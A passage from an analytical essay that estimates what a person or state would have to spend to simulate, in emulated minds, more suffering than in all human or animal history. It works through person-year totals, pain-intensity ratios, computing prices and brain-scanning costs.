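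These puzzles are harder for comparisons between species than for two runs of the same emulation at different speeds, because both runs contain the same moments and the same impressions of time. The remaining doubt is whether physical duration matters for its own sake. If it does, a subjective year that passes in a minute may contain only a minute's worth of suffering, and Saad and Bradley greatly overestimate how much their small population of very fast minds would suffer.

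This would barely affect the cost of suffering. If arithmetic is the limit, an actor can run more minds at normal speed for the same money and get the same number of subjective years. Only memory-bound emulations would lose their discount, which depends on speed, so a detailed emulated year would cost $350 million again. Counting clock time could even help the actor. A thousand minds running a thousand times slower than real time could share one H100, so a calendar year of suffering for each would cost $17.50 plus storage. Anyone who gives less weight to the suffering of fast minds because little clock time passes has to explain why these slow minds would not be suffering for the whole year.

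## What one actor would have to spend to exceed history

An actor would have to pay the price per subjective year multiplied by the historical threshold. Estimating that threshold starts with how many years people have lived in total.

### How many years people have lived

The Population Reference Bureau (PRB) estimates in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion people have been born since 190,000 BCE. It starts with two people, takes rough population figures for a dozen or so later dates, assumes steady growth between them, and applies a birth rate to each period. Before 1 CE, the rate is 80 births a year per 1,000 people, because PRB thinks life expectancy at birth averaged only about ten years.

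A count of births doesn't show how much living there was, since so many children died young. But the same table yields person-years. A population of 1,000 lives 1,000 person-years every year and, at PRB's early rate, has 80 births. So between 8000 BCE and 1 CE,

46 billion births ÷ 0.08 births per person-year = 575 billion person-years

Repeating this for every period up to 2022 gives about 2.0 trillion.

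Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a recount on a personal website, estimates only 66 billion births, with a range of 54 to 83 billion. It reports finding no source for any stable population with lives as short as PRB assumes, and uses life expectancies of 24 years for farming peoples and 30 for hunter-gatherers. Census papyri from Roman Egypt, for example, suggest 20 to 25 years. This cuts the number of births almost in half, but dividing them by the matching birth rates still gives about 1.8 trillion person-years. The two totals agree because person-years depend only on how many people were alive at each date, and the two sources use broadly similar populations. The recount is weakest before 10,000 BC, where the AI system Claude mostly guessed the populations, but that period supplies only about 5% of the total.

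The highest published estimate of total human life-years, 3.7 trillion, comes from Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, background research for the book *What We Owe the Future*. They multiply PRB's births by life expectancies of roughly 26 to 35 years for most of the past. These inputs are inconsistent, because PRB needs 80 births per 1,000 people only if people died younger than that, and a population with longer lives would have had fewer births. For 8000 BCE to 1 CE the method gives 1.2 trillion life-years, which implies an average of 150 million people alive, about twice what steady growth between PRB's population figures allows. Using PRB's own life expectancy, which they recognise conflicts with other evidence, Fabiano and Clare get 2.5 trillion. Both totals also include years that people now alive have yet to live.

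| Source | Births | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018), counting from 50,000 BC | About 110 billion | 1.65 trillion |
| Random Lives, calculated from its table | 66 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| PRB, calculated from its table | 117 billion | 2.0 trillion |
| Fabiano and Clare, with PRB's short lives | 117 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Fabiano and Clare, with longer lives | 117 billion | 3.7 trillion |

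The estimate also depends on the assumption of steady growth. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* applies two methods to the same ten data points. Assuming exponential growth between them gives about 93 billion births, while averaging the population at the start and end of each interval gives more than 140 billion. Real populations rose and crashed, so the true number could lie between these estimates or outside them. The choice of method would change the estimate of person-years by a similar factor of about 1.5.

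Two trillion is therefore the best single estimate, and the true figure is probably between about one and four trillion. The calculations below use one trillion (10^12) because it is easy to rescale. Doubling every total gives the results for two trillion.

### How much worse a year of torment is

The threshold also depends on the intensity ratio, the number of those person-years that one simulated year of torment counts for. A ratio of 1 would mean that torment is no worse than ordinary life, which is absurd. A very high ratio is also hard to believe, because it would mean that an average life of thirty years contains only as much suffering as a very short period of torment.

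| Intensity ratio | Torment that equals all the suffering in a thirty-year life |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years |
| 100 | About 3.6 months |
| 1,000 | 11 days |
| 25,000 | About 10 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 16 minutes |

Part of the ratio comes from time. Past people slept, ate and talked with friends, but an emulation's owner could deny it all of that. If an average person suffered for two hours a day, continuous torment of the same intensity would give a ratio of 12. The rest comes from intensity. If the torment were ten times as intense as the suffering in those two hours, the ratio would be 120, and if it were a hundred times as intense, 1,200.

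Researchers disagree about how wide the range of human pain is. Patients usually rate pain from 0 to 10, and many analysts treat a 10 as ten times a 1. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose instead that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that people have them often enough to matter for policy. They asked 97 adults to compare the two most painful experiences they could recall, and the two most pleasurable. Over half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. If intensity also halved with each further step down the list, seven steps would cover a factor of more than 100.

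This support is tentative, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy say. The sample is small, the survey relies on memory, and it is unclear what people mean when they call one pain twice as intense as another. The gap between a person's two worst remembered experiences also may not recur between milder ones. In a separate pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing, 56% of participants said they used a 0-to-10 scale linearly, but those questions were about how people judged their lives, not about moments of pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that both results could be right if people space their answers evenly up to about 8 and squeeze everything worse into the last two points.

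Cluster headaches support the idea that the top of the pain scale compresses large differences in intensity. The attacks cause severe pain behind the eye and typically last from 15 minutes to 3 hours. According to *Quantifying the global burden of extreme pain*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, 1,604 patients in an international survey rated them 9.7 out of 10 on average. Those who had given birth rated labour at 7.2, and those who had broken a bone rated that at 5.2. One calculation in the post counts a pain of 10 as ten thousand times as bad as a pain of 1. On that weighting, the roughly three million people with cluster headaches suffer more in total than the 1.2 billion with migraine. The weighting illustrates what would follow if pain varied very widely in intensity, but the size of that variation wasn't measured.

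A wide range doesn't translate directly into a high intensity ratio, though. If extreme pain counts for far more than mild pain, the great deal of extreme pain in history counts for more too. The ratio compares torment with the average past year, including its share of burns, infected wounds, famines and difficult births. If someone spent one week of a thirty-year life in pain as bad as the torment, the ratio for that life would be below 1,600, however pleasant the other 1,564 weeks were.

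Labour gives a rough check across the whole of history. Fabiano and Clare estimate that women have spent between 137 million and 659 million years in labour, out of their total of 3.7 trillion life-years. If labour were as bad as the torment and nobody had ever suffered in any other way, the ratio would be between 5,600 and 27,000. Labour may be milder than the worst torment, which would push the ratio up, but adding all other suffering would push it down. Slavery alone would add a lot. Fabiano and Clare estimate that people spent nearly a quarter of all life-years enslaved, though they say that any such figure is very uncertain. (They print the total as 850 million years, presumably meaning billion.)

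For torment within the human range, then, a ratio of 1,000 seems fairly high but defensible, while a ratio of a million does not. Getting to a million would take a mind that suffers more intensely than any person can. Shulman and Bostrom find it plausible that a larger, "more conscious" mind could contain a greater amount of a feeling, even one that already takes up all of a smaller mind's attention and overrides every other concern. A larger mind would presumably also need more computing, so a higher cost per year would offset some of the gain in intensity.

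No one has ever spent a whole year in torment, so any estimate of how bad it would be is a guess, even for pain within the human range. The cluster headache post estimates that the worst-affected group, chronic patients without treatment, spends 596 hours a year in attacks, or about 7% of the time. People also faint, go numb or become confused under prolonged pain. An emulation's owner could reverse these effects by restoring an earlier saved state, but the victim would then have shorter episodes with no memory of the ones before. If identical experiences don't add up, the total suffering would depend on how much the episodes differ.

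The calculations below use a main value of 1,000, which leaves a billion simulated years to buy, and a range of 10 to 1,000,000.

### Counting animals

Some proponents compare digital suffering with all the suffering in Earth's history, including that of other animals. Nobody has a good count of past animals or knows how much each suffered, so the next table uses round guesses. It weights each animal by its approximate number of neurons relative to a person's. A mouse has about 1/1,200 as many neurons as a person, a small fish perhaps 1/10,000, and an insect around one millionth.

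| Whose suffering counts | Alive at one time | For how many years | Weight | Equivalent human person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | | | 1 | 10^12 |
| Mammals | 10^11 | 66 million | 1/1,000 | 7 × 10^15 |
| All vertebrates, mostly fish | 10^13 | 500 million | 1/10,000 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Insects | 10^19 | 400 million | 1/1,000,000 | 4 × 10^21 |

Including mammals raises the threshold about 7,000-fold, including all vertebrates raises it 500,000-fold, and including insects raises it four billion-fold. The weights could be badly wrong, since neuron counts may have little to do with suffering and insects may not suffer at all. But at these weights, someone who gives insects a one-in-a-thousand chance of suffering would expect their total suffering to be eight times that of all vertebrates.

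An actor couldn't get around the larger threshold by simulating small animals instead of people. Simulating a fly's brain takes roughly a millionth of the computing that a human brain does, but under this weighting it also contributes about a millionth of the suffering. Small animals would help only if they suffer more per neuron than people do, but then the animals of the past would also count for more, and the threshold would rise again.

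### What the budgets buy

The four budgets range from $10,000, which a private individual could spend, through $1 million and $1 billion to $1 trillion, roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. The table shows the cost of matching one trillion person-years of human history at several prices per subjective year. Every price except the first is for a mind that needs 10^15 FLOP/s.

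| Price per subjective year | Intensity ratio of 1 | Intensity ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $350 million (detailed emulation) | $350 quintillion | $350 quadrillion |
| $17,500 (simple emulation on a rented H100) | $17.5 quadrillion | $17.5 trillion |
| $17.50 (electricity at the brain's efficiency) | $17.5 trillion | $17.5 billion |
| $0.017 (electricity for nearly error-free ordinary circuits) | $17 billion | $17 million |
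| $0.00025 (electricity at the Landauer limit) | $250 million | $250,000 |

At a ratio of 1, nobody could match history at present prices, because it would cost $17.5 quadrillion, about 150 times the world's annual economic output. A million dollars would cover a trillion years only at $0.000001 per year, which is 1/250 of the electricity cost at the Landauer limit. At that limit, electricity for the trillion years would cost $250 million, which any billionaire could afford.

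At a ratio of 1,000, every total falls by a factor of 1,000. A state with $1 trillion could then buy 57 million subjective years of simple emulation, about 6% of the billion it would need. That is uncomfortable, but the emulation doesn't exist, and running it would take all the world's AI chips for about a year. With detailed emulation, the same money would buy fewer than 2,900 years.

Someone with $10,000 would fall short even at the Landauer limit. The money would buy 40 million subjective years, which would match history only at a ratio of 25,000 or more, meaning that an average past life contained no more suffering than about ten hours of torment. With $1 million at the same limit, a ratio of 250 would be enough, which is well within the range that human pain could support. The claim that someone with "modest resources" could exceed history is therefore much easier to defend for a millionaire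 than for an ordinary household, and only if computing gets close to the physical limit.

Including other animals raises the cost further. At a ratio of 1,000 and the Landauer limit, matching the suffering of all mammals would cost about $1.7 billion, that of all vertebrates $125 billion, and that of insects $1 quadrillion, roughly nine times annual world economic output.

The Landauer rows also assume that the hardware is free. Under their assumptions, running a billion subjective years over ten calendar years would draw only about 29 kilowatts, roughly as much as two dozen American homes, which would be easy to hide. At $17.50 per subjective year, the same computation would draw about 2,000 megawatts, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce.

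### Scanning, software and storage

Someone has to pay for the first emulation before anyone can copy it. Zanichelli and colleagues show that the cost of mapping a brain's connections was about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and is heading toward about $1 by 2030. They estimate that a complete map would cost about $100 billion for a human brain and about $1 billion for a mouse brain.

The cost comes from the microscopes needed to scan a brain. At current speeds, imaging a mouse brain with electron microscopes would take one machine about 80 years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 machine-years. If each machine costs $2 million and lasts four years, the machines alone would cost nearly $100 billion. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until individual synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. It might reduce the cost to about $4 billion,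 but nobody has yet combined the fast optics and tissue preparation that this estimate depends on.

Laboratories could study how neurons change as they learn by growing them, stimulating them and then taking them apart. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be needed. An actor who only wanted to cause suffering might skip some of this work. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that emulating a human brain would take more than $10 billion and an alliance of governments, philanthropists and companies on the scale of the Human Genome Project.

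Making the first emulation is a one-time expense. Spread over a billion subjective years, $100 billion adds $100 to each, which is trivial next to the $17,500 a year for computing. As computing gets cheaper, the one-time expense becomes the larger one. At the Landauer limit, running the billion years would cost $250,000, and making the first emulation would cost up to 400,000 times as much. A millionaire could then afford the computing but not the first emulation, so the cheap-suffering argument needs the emulation to come from someone else, through theft, a leak or open publication.

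Keeping a stolen copy would cost much less than making one. The unpruned detailed emulation fills about 3.5 petabytes. At a cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month,

3,500 terabytes × $20 = $70,000 per month

A thief with $10,000 could rent storage for the emulation file for about four days. Buying 117 hard drives of 30 terabytes each to hold it would be cheaper in the long run. Copying the file over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take about a month, which gives a careful owner some chance to notice. The simplest emulation, at one byte per synapse, would cost $3,400 a month to store and take less than two days to copy.

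The cost of storage would stop hardly anyone who could afford to run the mind. Storing the detailed file in the cloud for a year costs $840,000, about a quarter of one percent of the $350 million needed to run the mind for that long. Storage costs would matter only if computing became extremely cheap while storage did not.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from a baseline of $17.5 trillion, which assumes a simple emulation at $17,500 per subjective year, an intensity ratio of 1,000, and a comparison with human history only. It then changes one assumption at a time, from the value that makes torment cheapest to the value that makes it most expensive.

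| Assumption | Cheapest value | Most expensive value | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 10^13 FLOP/s, $175 a year | Level 6, chemistry in every compartment, $175 trillion a year | 12 |
| Animals | Humans only | Insects included | 9.6 |
| Price of computing | Landauer limit, $0.00025 a year | 2026 prices, $17,500 a year | 7.8 |
| Intensity ratio | 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Credence that emulations suffer | Certain | 1% | 2 |
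| Speedup | 37 times, for a memory-bound simple emulation | None | 1.6 |
| Person-years in history | 1.65 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 0.35 |

The ranking depends on the endpoints chosen for each range. If the fidelity range ran only from the $17,500 estimate to the $350 million one, it would cover 4.3 orders of magnitude and fall below the price of computing and the intensity ratio. If only mammals counted alongside humans, the range for animals would cover 3.8 orders. The last three rows would rank near the top only under much stranger assumptions. Even a credence of one in a hundred thousand would move the total by only five orders.

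The assumptions also differ in how far evidence can settle them. Experiments on fish and flies could narrow the range for fidelity within about a decade, and the price of computing will become clear with time. The weight given to an insect and the intensity ratio depend partly on moral judgement, so two careful people could still differ a thousandfold after seeing more data. Doubling the precision of the person-years figure would be unlikely to change anyone's view of the argument.

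In the table, the emulation's level of detail affects both its electricity cost and the probability that it suffers. At the Landauer limit, electricity cost rises in proportion to the arithmetic performed, from $0.00025 a year for a simple mind to about $0.30 for the detailed one, so an actor running the detailed emulation can't assume the lowest price. More detail also makes the emulation more likely to suffer, which offsets a little of the added cost.

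### When each budget would be enough

The last table combines the assumptions and adds the price trend. It starts from 2026 prices and assumes that computation per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the rate Epoch AI measured for recent chips. Each date is the year when the budget would buy enough suffering to match history. "Never" means the actor would need computation to be priced below the cost of the electricity it would use at the Landauer limit at room temperature.

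| Scenario | Simulated years needed | Cost at 2026 prices | $10,000 | $1 million | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple emulation, ratio 1,000,000 | 1 million | $17.5 billion | 2061 | 2050 | 2033 | Already |
| Simple emulation, ratio 1,000 | 1 billion | $17.5 trillion | Never | 2067 | 2050 | 2033 |
| Simple emulation, ratio 10 | 100 billion | $1.75 quadrillion | Never | Never | 2061 | 2044 |
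| Detailed emulation, ratio 1,000 | 1 billion | $350 quadrillion | Never | Never | 2074 | 2057 |
| Simple emulation, ratio 1,000, all vertebrates | 5 × 10^14 | $8.8 quintillion | Never | Never | Never | 2065 |
| Detailed emulation, ratio 1,000, all vertebrates | 5 × 10^14 | $1.75 × 10^23 | Never | Never | Never | Never |

For the $1 million entry in the second row, for example, dividing $1 million by a billion years gives $0.001 per year. The cost per year would have to halve about 24 times to fall from $17,500 to $0.001, which takes 41 years.

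Each tenfold increase in the total delays a date by 5.6 years, as long as the price stays above the limit. If people have lived two trillion years instead of one trillion, every date is 1.7 years later. If the chance that emulations suffer is 10%, the dates at which their expected suffering could match history's are 5.6 years later.

Slower progress would change the dates more. At the older measured rate of one doubling every 2.46 years, the 2050 entries become 2061 and the 2033 entries become 2036. The detailed emulation is more sensitive to slower progress because memory determines its cost. If that cost fell only as fast as memory size per dollar has improved on Nvidia's chips, the 2057 entry would become about 2173.

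All the dates after 2060 also require circuits that use less energy than ordinary ones probably can. If ordinary circuits cannot improve beyond about 66 times the Landauer limit, those entries become "never". A million dollars would then be enough only in the first row, where the victims suffer far more intensely than any human.

Scientists expect a human emulation to take a few decades, so a state that had the money in 2033 would have nothing to run unless one arrived much sooner. To run a billion subjective years in ten calendar years, it would also need 100 million H100-equivalents working continuously, about twice the number likely to exist at the end of 2026.

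For a billionaire in 2050, the obstacles look smaller. The billion mind-years would still take the same amount of computation, but at $1 per subjective year the project could draw at most about 114 megawatts, the load of one ordinary-sized data center. If the world by then had the 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s of Shiller's example, the project would need half a percent of it for ten years. The cheap-suffering argument is strongest in this scenario, which requires a simple emulation to be enough for suffering, a ratio of about 1,000, a threshold that leaves out animals, fourteen more doublings in price-performance, and a finished human emulation that the billionaire can obtain.
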